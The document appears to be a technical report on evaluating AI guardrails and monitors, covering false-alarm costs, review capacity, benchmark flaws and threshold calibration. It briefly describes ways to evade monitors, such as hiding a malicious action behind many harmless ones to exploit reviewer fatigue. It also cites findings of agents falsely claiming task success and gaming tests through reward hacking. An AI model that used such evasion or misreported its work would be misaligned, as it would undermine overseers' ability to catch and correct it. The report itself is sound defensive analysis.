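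A guardrail can beat both baselines and still have a badly chosen threshold. To compare two settings, an operator has to divide the extra false alarms by the extra catches. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on language models that check work for errors, does this for 1,000 items, half of them flawed. Giving the checker a detailed trace of how each item came about lowered its miss rate from 1.4% to 0% but raised its false-positive rate from 39% to 60%. That is seven fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the trace is worth using only if a miss does more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. In real work, probably fewer than half the items are flawed. If only 1% were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to do nearly 1,500 times as much harm.

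### What a false alarm costs in each design

Ulvila and Gaffney count two costs of a false alarm: the responder's time and slower service for users during the investigation. With AI guardrails, the cost depends mostly on what the surrounding system does after the alarm.

| What the alarm does | Who pays when it is false | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the request | the user | how urgent the request was, and whether rewording it works |
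| Sends it to a weaker model | the user | how much worse the weaker model's answer is |
| Denies an agent's action and asks for another | the user, in time and computation | whether a safe alternative exists, and whether the run stops |
| Sends it to a human reviewer | the operator, and the person whose conversation a stranger reads | minutes per case, and how private the material is |
| Restricts an account | the user, or everyone in an organisation | how long the restriction lasts, and how easy it is to appeal |

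Changing how the operator handles flagged requests can help as much as improving the classifier. Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms when each false alarm blocks a user, so the guardrail in the example is slightly worse than none. If the operator instead reroutes flagged requests to a weaker model, and this harms an innocent user a tenth as much as blocking, a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and the same guardrail is clearly worth having. The gain is smaller if the weaker model gives harmful users some of the help they wanted, because each catch then prevents less harm.

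### Review capacity

Unlike the other costs of false alarms, reviewers' time is limited. Erbacher's analyst can check 12 alarms an hour, but Erbacher also cites a real alert volume equivalent to at least 14 an hour, 52% of them false. At that rate, a single analyst would fall behind by at least two alarms every hour.

Queues build up even when reviewers are fast enough on average. If alarms arrive at random and review times vary randomly around five minutes (a standard queueing model), the average time from alarm to decision is 1/(12 − a) hours, where a is the number of alarms per hour. That is 10 minutes at six alarms an hour, 20 minutes at nine and a full hour at eleven. An hour's delay may not matter for a fraud case, but it could make a warning of imminent violence useless.

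Suppose the guardrail in the example handles a million requests a day, and the operator employs 20 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. They can check 1,920 alarms a day, but 10,094 arrive. After ten days, more than 81,000 alarms are waiting, which would take the reviewers over six weeks to clear. If they pick alarms at random, they read 19% of them and find 18 of the 95 harmful requests the guardrail flags each day.

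Suppose that at a stricter threshold the guardrail detects 70% of harmful requests, with a false-positive rate of 0.185%. It then raises about 1,920 alarms a day, and the reviewers read all of them and find 70 harmful requests. The guardrail detects a smaller share of harmful requests than at the old threshold (70% against 95%), but the reviewers find almost four times as many. They would also find 70 if they kept the old threshold and read only the 1,920 highest-scoring alarms. Once the review queue is full, reading an extra alarm means leaving another unread, so the threshold depends on review capacity instead of the formula C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

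*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of how security teams handle alerts, defines an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. In the example it is 81%, which readers would not see in a report of only the guardrail's error rates. The survey also cites measurements from one large security centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Finding one such attack by reading every alert, at five minutes per alert, would take over 800 hours. That could still be worthwhile for an attack that would shut down a hospital, but few teams have that much time.

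Sorting alarms is safer than deleting some of them. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) describes a method that ranks an agent monitor's alarms for human review but leaves the monitor's decisions in force, on the grounds that a high rank does not certify an alarm as safe.

### Reviewers miss more when harm is rare

In the examples so far, reviewers recognised every harmful request they read. Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often a target appeared in the images people searched. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), the miss rate in that experiment was 7% when half the images contained a target and 30% when 1% did.

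The guardrail's review queue resembles the second condition, since only 0.9% of the flagged requests are harmful. If reviewers missed 30% of the 95 harmful requests, they would find about 67, and false alarms per harmful request found would rise from 105 to 150. However, a reviewer who reads a whole conversation may be less prone to such misses than someone glancing at a picture.

According to Kunar and colleagues, when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets stays about the same, so they move along the ROC curve to a stricter operating point. The slope formula gives the same shift when harm becomes rarer and costs stay fixed, so the habit is usually sensible. It becomes a problem when a miss is far worse than a false alarm and the reviewer doesn't adjust enough for that.

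Training does not remove the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe that compared experts' readings of the same cancers in two settings. The experts missed 30% in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set with many cancers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for airport security officers and for drivers watching for hazards.

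How often each kind of target appears also affects how reliably people detect it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A review team that sees fraud every day and a biological threat once a year might therefore have a good average detection rate but a poor rate for biological threats.

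Attempts to fix this have often just moved people back along the curve. In one experiment by Kunar and colleagues, 60 untrained volunteers each looked through 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. The volunteers could correct their previous answer, because some misses in such tasks are slips of the finger. A third of the volunteers were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. They then missed fewer cancers than volunteers who got no feedback, but they raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with cancer from those without did not measurably change. When the false feedback covered both misses and false alarms, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose. In a later experiment, stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce misses.

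*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people detect rare targets. Only one raised detection. It gave people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned whether they were right, but it also raised false alarms. Having two people search together did not help, although Kunar and colleagues cite other work in which a second reader did. A guardrail's operator could adapt the successful remedy by planting known harmful cases in the review queue and telling reviewers how they did. The operator could also use the planted cases to measure the reviewers' miss rate, which would otherwise be unknown.

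### How people respond to unreliable alarms

False alarms can also change how people treat later alarms. Automation researchers distinguish compliance, how a person responds when an alarm sounds, from reliance, how the person behaves when it is silent. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steer a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was hard to read and failed in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

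The researchers measured how well each group told failures from normal readings using d′, which is higher for better discrimination. Students with no alarm scored 3.03, those with the miss-prone alarm 2.61 and those with the false-alarm-prone alarm 2.04. Only the last score was significantly worse than the score with no alarm. Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm also steered worse than those with the perfect alarm, even when their alarm was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge themselves. The false alarms had damaged reliance as well as compliance, although this alarm never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded.

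A year later, Wickens and Colcombe reported nearly the opposite in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. Student pilots did a steering task while an alert warned them of possible collisions. The alert was right 75% of the time in both experiments, but it made equal numbers of misses and false alarms in the first and four false alarms per miss in the second. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less, but their accuracy and steering improved. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a higher false-alarm rate can be justified because alerts that miss things do harm.

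The results may conflict partly because the false-alarm rates differed. The damaging alarm in the gauge experiment sounded in 80% of the trials without a failure, while the pilots' alert sounded for 47% of harmless aircraft. The pilot result also compares two separate experiments, so something other than the alert could have contributed. Neither study tested the conditions of a typical guardrail. The worst alarm in the gauge experiment was still right 56% of the times it sounded. In *Cry Wolf* (2020), some participants sorted 50 security alerts, of which seven were real. That precision of 14% is still about fifteen times that of the guardrail in the base-rate example.

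Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an automated aid, such as an alarm, must be to help people. They used 35 comparisons from 16 studies between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid significantly helped or hurt, then fitted a line to the scores. The aid stopped helping when it was right less than 70% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a US Federal Aviation Administration study, repeated the analysis with 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of this score. They estimated 65%, with a wider interval of 39% to 72%.

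Neither figure is safe to apply to a guardrail. Only two of Rein and colleagues' 12 studies found any harm from automation. Both came from the same research group, and without them there was no crossover point to estimate. Precision was not reliably related to performance in their data, and the apparent harm from a high false-positive rate reversed when they removed four extreme results.

A more basic problem is that "reliability" here means accuracy, which counts every harmless case that passes without an alarm. The guardrail in the base-rate example is 99% reliable by this measure, yet more than 99% of its alarms are false. Rein and colleagues had the same problem when judging software that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft. The software met the 65% threshold when they counted all the aircraft pairs it correctly ignored, but not when they counted none.

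Hospitals provide evidence from real work, but it is hard to interpret. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. The paper compares these rates with its own system, in which 25% of the weakest alerts and 66% of the strongest were correct. This comparison assumes that overridden alerts are roughly the false ones, but the paper also acknowledges that clinicians who see many poor alerts may start to override useful ones. A 96% override rate could therefore come from a terrible alarm or from a mediocre one that people have learned to dismiss, and the overridden cases have to be checked to tell which.

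### Stricter thresholds leave harder false alarms

The threshold rule treats C_FP as constant, but a false alarm that passes a strict threshold may be harder to recognise as false. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on face recognition, where a false alarm is a match between two different people. The study used false matches from four commercial algorithms at three security settings. At the loosest setting, the false matches had scores that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people would reach. At the strictest, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million would. Each of 801 untrained reviewers judged nine false matches and three true ones from a single algorithm.

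Reviewers caught false matches, but they were less likely to catch those from stricter settings. Results also varied between the algorithms, even though their error rates were comparable. Two guardrails with the same false-positive rate could therefore need different amounts of human work, and an operator who tightens a threshold to reduce reviewers' workload may find that they take longer on each remaining alarm or misjudge more of them.

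The experiment had many reviewers but only three false matches per setting for each algorithm, so a few unusual faces could explain the differences between algorithms. Edakoth and colleagues also made the task harder by choosing the most similar pairs at each setting, to estimate the low end of human performance. But the task was easier in another respect, because three quarters of the pairs were errors and reviewers had no reason to expect the next pair to be a correct match.

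*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models reviewers who also tire. A guardrail scores 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to be difficult, and sends the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, but reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. If the guardrail sends everything, 57% of the dangerous actions get through. If it sends 64% of actions, which is the best share, 42% of the dangerous ones get through, even though the guardrail approves some of them by itself. If the reviewer can do 50 reviews before tiring instead of 25, the best share rises to 72%.

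In the same model, an attacker can hide one malicious action behind harmless ones. After 50 harmless actions, a guardrail that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer lets the attack through 40% of the time. A guardrail that sends 26% withstands the attack until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions. As Turan acknowledges, these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, which is not based on data from real reviewers. They still indicate that an operator should measure whether reviewers catch fewer planted cases late in a long queue than early in it.

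### When nobody knows what a miss costs

A common objection is that nobody can say how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one catastrophic miss, such as failing to detect an agent that sabotages a power grid. Medicine has the same difficulty. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* recommends plotting net benefit over a range of reasonable exchange rates between false alarms and misses, since the right rate is subjective. Often one option is best across the whole range.

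The guardrail in the example is better than having no alarms if a miss is more than 105 times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging everything would catch five more harmful requests but raise 989,901 more false alarms, so it is better than the guardrail only if a miss is more than about 198,000 times as bad. Someone who thinks a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm and someone who thinks it is 100,000 times as bad should therefore both prefer the guardrail to either baseline, though they would probably disagree about its threshold.

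The same calculation can handle uncertainty about the base rate, because the base rate and the costs affect the result only through the product of the odds of harm, π/(1 − π), and the cost ratio, C_FN/C_FP. A guardrail with 95% detection and a 1% false-positive rate beats both baselines whenever this product is between about 0.0105 and 19.8. If catastrophic requests are a thousand times rarer than ordinary harmful ones and a thousand times worse, the product is about the same for both.

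If one guardrail detects more harm and raises fewer false alarms than another, it is better however bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Otherwise, the choice depends on whether that ratio is above or below a break-even value. Auto mode's first stage alone missed 6.6% of overstepping actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, while both stages together missed 17% and blocked 0.4%. If one action in 1,000 overstepped, the first stage alone would be the better choice only if a miss was more than about 780 times as bad as a false block. An operator may not know the true ratio but may be confident that it is above or below 780.

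A range of cost ratios is less useful at the extreme. Anyone who weights a miss above the range's upper limit has to conclude that the system should refuse every request or have a person check each one, regardless of which guardrails are available. Separate guardrails for separate harms make this less drastic, since an operator can block nearly everything in one narrow area of virology and still answer questions about cooking.

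The limits also depend on the guardrail's detection rate in deployment. If attackers learned to evade the guardrail, so that it caught 3% of harmful requests instead of 95%, a miss would have to be more than about 3,300 times as bad as a false alarm for the guardrail to be worth having.

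## Labelled benchmarks: what accuracy, F1 and AUROC scores show

The detection and false-positive rates in these calculations usually come from a labelled benchmark, a fixed set of examples that people or other classifiers have marked as harmful or harmless. Testers run a guardrail on every example and count how often it agrees with the labels. The guardrail's score therefore depends partly on which examples the benchmark's makers chose and how they labelled them.

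### How benchmarks are assembled

Most guardrail benchmarks pool older public datasets. Harsh and colleagues combined four of them into 79,331 prompts, 54.7% of them unsafe, and tested 14 open guardrails on them. One dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, supplied 85% of the prompts, including all the safe ones. Its prompts count as unsafe if Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, scores them above 0.5, so for most of this benchmark, accuracy measures how often a guardrail agrees with another classifier.

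*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) uses about 200 examples from each of seven benchmarks. Roughly half are harmful, because a guardrail that flags everything would score well on a benchmark with only harmful examples. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, pools 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets, and about 73% of them are attacks. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing datasets for each covering only some risks and for using inconsistent categories. It introduces a benchmark with 32,460 human-labelled examples and 15 categories of harm.

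Comparisons typically lead with one F1 score per guardrail. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason before answering, calls F1 a "reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness". Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks guardrails by their average F1 on three datasets. *RePolicy* (2026) averages F1 over six, weighting each equally regardless of its size or share of unsafe examples. When Goehausen and Sousa collected competitors' published results, they found the false-positive rate least often. An operator can't work out precision or costs without that rate.

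### Accuracy and F1 depend on the mix of examples

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones is only 99.0% accurate, so judged by accuracy alone, it is worse than no monitor.

On a mostly harmful test set, accuracy instead favours guardrails that flag a lot. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts, about 65% of them harmful. The smallest version of Meta's LlamaGuard 3, with 1 billion parameters, was 60% accurate and the 8-billion version 48%. The small model flagged 58% of harmful prompts and 36% of harmless ones, while the large one flagged 22% and 3%. The small model scored higher largely because it flagged more prompts and most of the prompts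 were harmful, though Young takes the result as a sign that bigger guardrails may be worse. If only 1% of prompts were harmful, the small model would be 64% accurate and the large one 97%.

A monitor that never flags anything has an F1 of zero, but F1 still depends on the base rate. A guardrail that flags everything detects all the harm, and its precision equals the base rate π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). That is 0.71 on Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, higher than the scores of eight of the 14 guardrails they tested. It is 0.84 on Goehausen and Sousa's benchmark, which makes their detector's 0.97 less impressive than it looks, although its false-positive rate was only 1%.

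Harsh and colleagues tried other cut-offs for calling a RealToxicityPrompts example unsafe. With the cut-off at 0.3, 91% of the benchmark was unsafe and Qwen Guard had an F1 of 0.82. With the cut-off at 0.7, 25% was unsafe and its F1 was 0.49, even though its detection rate rose from 71% to 92%. The scores changed only because the labels did, since Qwen Guard's decisions were the same in both cases. At the 0.3 cut-off, flagging everything would have given an F1 of 0.95, higher than that of any of the five guardrails compared.

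Averages of F1 have the same weakness. XSTest, one of Artificial Analysis' three datasets, is 44% unsafe, while ToxicChat, another of the three, consists of real user prompts and is about 7% unsafe. The guardrail in this report's first example, with 80% detection and a 5% false-positive rate, would have an F1 of about 0.86 on XSTest and 0.65 on ToxicChat, even though both rates are the same on the two datasets.

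Guardrails with nearly equal F1 can also make very different mistakes. *Exstill* (2026), another vendor's test, used 72,229 examples from 21 benchmarks. The vendor's 4-billion-parameter guardrail scored within a point of Qwen Guard on F1 but flagged 9.8% of harmless content, less than half Qwen Guard's rate. The test counted "controversial" labels as safe or unsafe on each benchmark, whichever gave the better F1. An operator has to choose one reading before seeing the answers, so these figures are slightly too favourable to some models.

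### A ranking that reverses

Hu compared four dedicated guardrails with six general-purpose language models instructed to act as moderators. Hu reports false alarms and misses separately, so readers can recalculate F1 for traffic in which harm is rarer. The table applies these error rates to a set that is half harmful and to traffic that is 1% harmful.

| Moderator | False-positive rate | Miss rate | F1 if half is harmful | F1 if 1% is harmful |
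|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| General-purpose models (average rates) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.65 | 0.19 |

On the balanced set, the general-purpose models beat ShieldGemma, a Google guardrail, by 0.76 to 0.65. At a 1% base rate they lose by 0.05 to 0.19. With detection rate d and false-positive rate f, the formula is

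F1 = 2d / (1 + d + f(1 − π)/π)

The factor (1 − π)/π, where π is the share of content that is harmful, is 1 on a balanced set and 99 when 1% is harmful, so false alarms grow from a minor term in the denominator to almost all of it. ShieldGemma scores higher than the general-purpose models when less than about 29% of the content is harmful.

This doesn't make ShieldGemma the better choice at 1%. Out of a million items, the general-purpose models would catch 3,200 more harmful ones than ShieldGemma and raise about 288,000 more false alarms, or 90 per extra catch. If a miss is worse than 90 false alarms, the moderators with an F1 of 0.05 are worth more than the one with 0.19. F1 can't settle the matter because it contains no information about costs. (WildGuard makes fewer errors of both kinds than the general-purpose average, though its training data and Aegis's each overlap with one of the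 seven benchmarks.)

Hu finds a similar reversal using costs. OLMo-2-7B is fourth of the five ranked general-purpose models on F1, but has the lowest cost when at most 5% of content is harmful. The comparison omits the option of having no moderator. OLMo gains an average of 4.7 points of detection per point of false positives, against 4.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. By those averages, either Qwen2.5-7B or no moderator has a lower cost than OLMo at any base rate and cost ratio, although the margin is small enough to be sampling error.

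Hu's error rates are also specific to the prompt used. Each model answered (A) to flag an item and (B) to let it pass. When Hu swapped the letters for a set of moral judgments, OLMo's false-positive rate rose from 3% to 73% and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%.

### Detectors that recognise the dataset

Unlike F1, AUROC doesn't change with the share of harmful examples, but it does depend on where the test examples come from. A guardrail with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful examples at a strict threshold.

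Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity to detect harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads). The training data were 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. Fomin first used standard five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles the pooled examples, splits them into five parts, and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, AUROC was 0.996.

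In that procedure, the training and test parts contain examples from the same 18 sources. Fomin merged one source of only 114 examples into a much larger one of the same kind, then trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, meaning that the classifier ranked a malicious example below a benign one in 8.8% of pairs, up from 0.4%. Across the four underlying models in the study, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

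Leaving a dataset out of training reduced performance much more on some datasets than on others. The classifier wrongly flagged under 1% of emails from the energy company Enron when other Enron emails were in its training data, and 17% when none were. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on jayavibhav, a mixed set of attacks and ordinary prompts, but barely changed on another mixed set, safeguard. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of plainly harmful requests, but as unseen datasets they gave detection rates of 91% and 43%.

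The most likely explanation is that a classifier can often infer an example's label from its source dataset. Six of the datasets in the pool are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign. Together they supply 61% of the examples, and for those, identifying the source is enough to determine the label. Across the whole pool, always guessing the more common label in each example's source dataset would be right about 90% of the time. Fomin trained a classifier only to identify the source, and it was 96.6% accurate.

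Single-class datasets can't fully explain the gap, because cross-validation still overstated accuracy by 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mixture of labels. Fomin also searched the 50 features with the most weight in one classifier for "shortcuts", meaning features that lost at least half their weight when some dataset was left out of training. There were 14, but deleting them changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

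Seven standard remedies did little or nothing:

| Remedy | Change on unseen datasets (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Deleting shortcut features (on Gemma 3 27B) | +0.7 |
| Training against a second classifier that guesses the source | +0.4, unstable between runs |
| Balancing harmful and harmless examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Giving small datasets more weight (two versions) | −0.5 and −1.0 |
| Balancing kinds of attack | −0.8 |
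| Removing the directions in the data that identify the source | −1.75 |

The last remedy raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset of email attacks but lowered it by 34 points on a dataset of attacks through tools. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a source also helps identify an attack.

Specialised guardrails also perform unevenly across benchmarks. In *UniGuard* (2026), the guardrail AgentDoG-4B did best on one benchmark of agent behaviour but did worse when it had to apply a written policy. PolicyGuard-4B did well on a policy benchmark but failed on the agent one.

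Unwanted clues can also get into examples that one team writes by hand. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) studied whether monitors notice an assistant giving one customer's data to another. Two leading language models reviewed an early version of the test and approved all 40 scenarios, but a simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later of the two in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Removing this bias overturned three of Xu's findings.

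Leaving out whole datasets predicts performance on new material much better than a random split does. The estimate can still be too high if the remaining datasets were made by similar methods, and it could be too high or too low if none of them resembles live traffic. The test also doesn't measure how the guardrail performs against an attacker who studies it and adapts. Goehausen and Sousa run this test as a diagnostic, and scores on one role-playing dataset were far lower than on the rest, but their headline figures come from random splits.

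### Old prompts and new ones

A benchmark is contaminated if its examples, or close copies, were in the data used to train the guardrail or the model it is built on. The guardrail may then score well because it has memorized those examples. Goehausen and Sousa think the best-known public prompt-injection sets are almost certainly in the training data of any modern detector built on a language model, including their own.

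Young compared the accuracy of guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was 33.8%. All nine guardrails with published results on both sets were less accurate on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

The mix of examples again explains part of the drop in accuracy. About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, against 93% of the new ones, so guardrails that rarely flag anything were bound to lose accuracy. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, and it would have fallen by about 24 even if its error rates had not changed. The mix explains only about three of the 57 points that Qwen3Guard lost. Its detection rate must have fallen from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

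The drop is a real failure, but contamination may not be the cause. Most of the public prompts are openly harmful requests or well-known jailbreaks, while many of the new ones use a professional pretext, such as a supposed vendor asking how to get into a company's vendor database. A guardrail that was never trained on a public benchmark might miss these too, and without context some of them could be innocent. Young acknowledges that the drop might reflect a different style of prompt, and that the new prompts may favour attacks the author expected to work. A tester would need new prompts of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones to isolate the effect of contamination.

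Young also recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, and singles out Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for the smallest gap, with its score falling from 56% to 50%. A small gap alone doesn't show that a guardrail works well, because random guessing would have no gap.

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report the largest drop in F1 between test sets. An existing detector, protectai-v2, scored 1.000 on their own 50-example test, which overlaps with public data, and 0.000 on 200 examples from JailbreakBench. They call this evidence of memorisation.

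The samples are small, and a perfect score on 50 examples is compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%. But chance can't explain a fall from catching everything to catching nothing, so the contents of the two tests matter. The first includes prompt injections and jailbreaks, which protectai-v2 is designed to find. The second consists of harmful requests and harmless counterparts, and a plain request for malware is not an injection. Fomin tested a ProtectAI detector of the same generation and found that it caught all attempts to extract a password, 74% of jailbreaks and none of the plainly harmful requests. The fall in score therefore doesn't show whether the detector had memorised the first test or was just built for a different task from the one in the second.

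The F1 of 0.000 is also odd because Neves and colleagues say they tried many thresholds and kept the best F1. On a half-harmful set, a threshold low enough to flag everything gives 0.67, so they probably didn't try one that low. Their own detector's F1 on JailbreakBench was 0.71, only slightly better than flagging everything, and it flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. On their 50-example test, its F1 was 0.77 at the default threshold and 0.92 at a threshold that suited those examples. Neves and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold on the test set inflates the result.

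### Does general ability predict monitoring skill?

Many monitors are general-purpose language models instructed to watch for misconduct. A model's scores in mathematics or programming don't measure its false-positive rate or detection rate as a monitor, or whether it has the information needed to recognise misconduct, so the model with the best scores may not be the best monitor.

There is little direct evidence on whether more capable models make better monitors, and it is mixed. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between nine models' scores on a general capability index and their AUROC at telling sabotaged research from honest research. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports that a more capable monitor is better at separating reward hacking, in which an agent games the test of its work, from honest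 failure. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), most of the models with a good balance between misses and false alarms were proprietary.

In the easiest version of Xu's customer-data test, the assistant gives a value of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program gets every case right. Nine language models averaged 61%, where guessing scores 50%, and Xu detected no relation between a model's capability and its shortfall. When Xu told the models to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field, the average rose from 59% to 84%, so the models were able to spot the leak but mostly didn't until they were told what to check.

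These results conflict less than they appear to. With nine models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.59 runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.9. According to the sabotage study, nine related models can't establish a general trend, and Xu warns that a sample of nine would reveal only a large effect. Xu's models, which range from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind the current best.

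Differences between comparable models may be small. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about equally well with a range of basic prompts. The prompt's wording can matter much more. Fomin tested Llama 3.1 8B with four prompts for detecting injections. With one prompt, the model caught 11% of injections at a 1.4% false-positive rate, and with another it caught 93% at 18.9%.

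Narrow classifiers sometimes outperform general-purpose language models. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to detect false claims by agents that they had finished a task. For the same amount of human review, classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these claims as the best language-model judge. The classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples from the same kind of work.

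Greater ability probably helps a monitor follow a subtle argument or understand unfamiliar code, but the evidence doesn't support treating ability as a substitute for testing the monitor, with its actual prompt, on the harm it is supposed to catch.

### Task success of the guarded system

Developers also report how often the guarded system completes its tasks, which measures the agent's usefulness. Comparing task success with and without a monitor can show how much the monitor disrupts work, but a monitor that never raises an alarm causes no disruption and catches nothing. A completed task can also be unsafe. For example, an agent that clears out old branches may also delete some the user wanted to keep, and still pass a test that checks only whether the old branches are gone.

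Task success is even less informative if it relies on the agent's own account. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the agent claimed success in 3% of failed runs in one group of tasks and in 45% to 48% of failed runs in others.

A model that performs better on tasks is not necessarily easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) compared models' task scores with how much their written reasoning reveals to a monitor, and found a weak relationship whose direction varied by model and subject. For the small model Qwen3-4B, it was negative in mathematics and positive in programming.

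A guardrail's value depends partly on what the guarded model already refuses by itself. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) adjusted each monitor's threshold until it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then compared the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flagged with the share that the model refused. The monitors did no better than the model. Few guardrail benchmarks include this comparison.

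### What benchmarks do well

Labelled benchmarks are cheap and repeatable. Xu's study made nearly 27,000 model calls and cost about $6. Comparisons between guardrails can also be stable even on small samples. When Hu cut each of the seven benchmarks to 100 examples, the F1 ranking of the five main models stayed the same in all 200 random draws. It also stayed the same when any one benchmark was removed.

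Fixed examples are particularly useful for regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work. Suppose a developer retrains a guardrail that is 80% accurate and reruns Hu's 1,400 or so examples. The new version gets 12 examples wrong that the old one got right, and 3 right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by 0.6 points, well within the margin of error of about 2 points. But if the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen only about 3.5% of the time. The developer can also read the 12 new mistakes to see whether they have anything in common. Goehausen and Sousa rerun their diagnostic checks at every release.

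Benchmarks can also rule out weak detectors. Deepset's detector, which Fomin tested, caught nearly every attack but flagged 82% of benign prompts, which would be acceptable only with very unusual traffic. *AutoMonitor-Bench* found many models with both more misses and more false alarms than some alternative, which rules them out for traffic like the benchmark's. The benchmark does have to match the detector's purpose. Protectai-v2 looks worthless on a test of plainly harmful requests, but an operator who wants to stop password theft might reasonably keep it.

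## Tests on ordinary traffic: whether a threshold keeps its false-positive rate

A benchmark can supply the harmless examples for a calibration set, but the operator needs the target false-positive rate to hold on ordinary traffic, meaning requests or actions sampled from real use. Whether the rate holds depends on how many examples the developer scored and how closely they resemble that traffic.

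### A 1% threshold rests on two or three scores

For a 1% target, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the calibration scores, the value that 1% of them exceed. With 200 harmless examples, the developer sets the threshold at the third-highest score, so that two examples, or 1%, would raise an alarm. The other 197 scores could take any lower values without changing the threshold.

Another sample of 200 examples from the same traffic would have a different third-highest score, and so a different threshold. In 90% of such samples, the guardrail's true false-positive rate would be between 0.4% and 3.1%. With 2,000 examples, the threshold would be the 21st-highest score and the range would narrow to 0.7%–1.5%.

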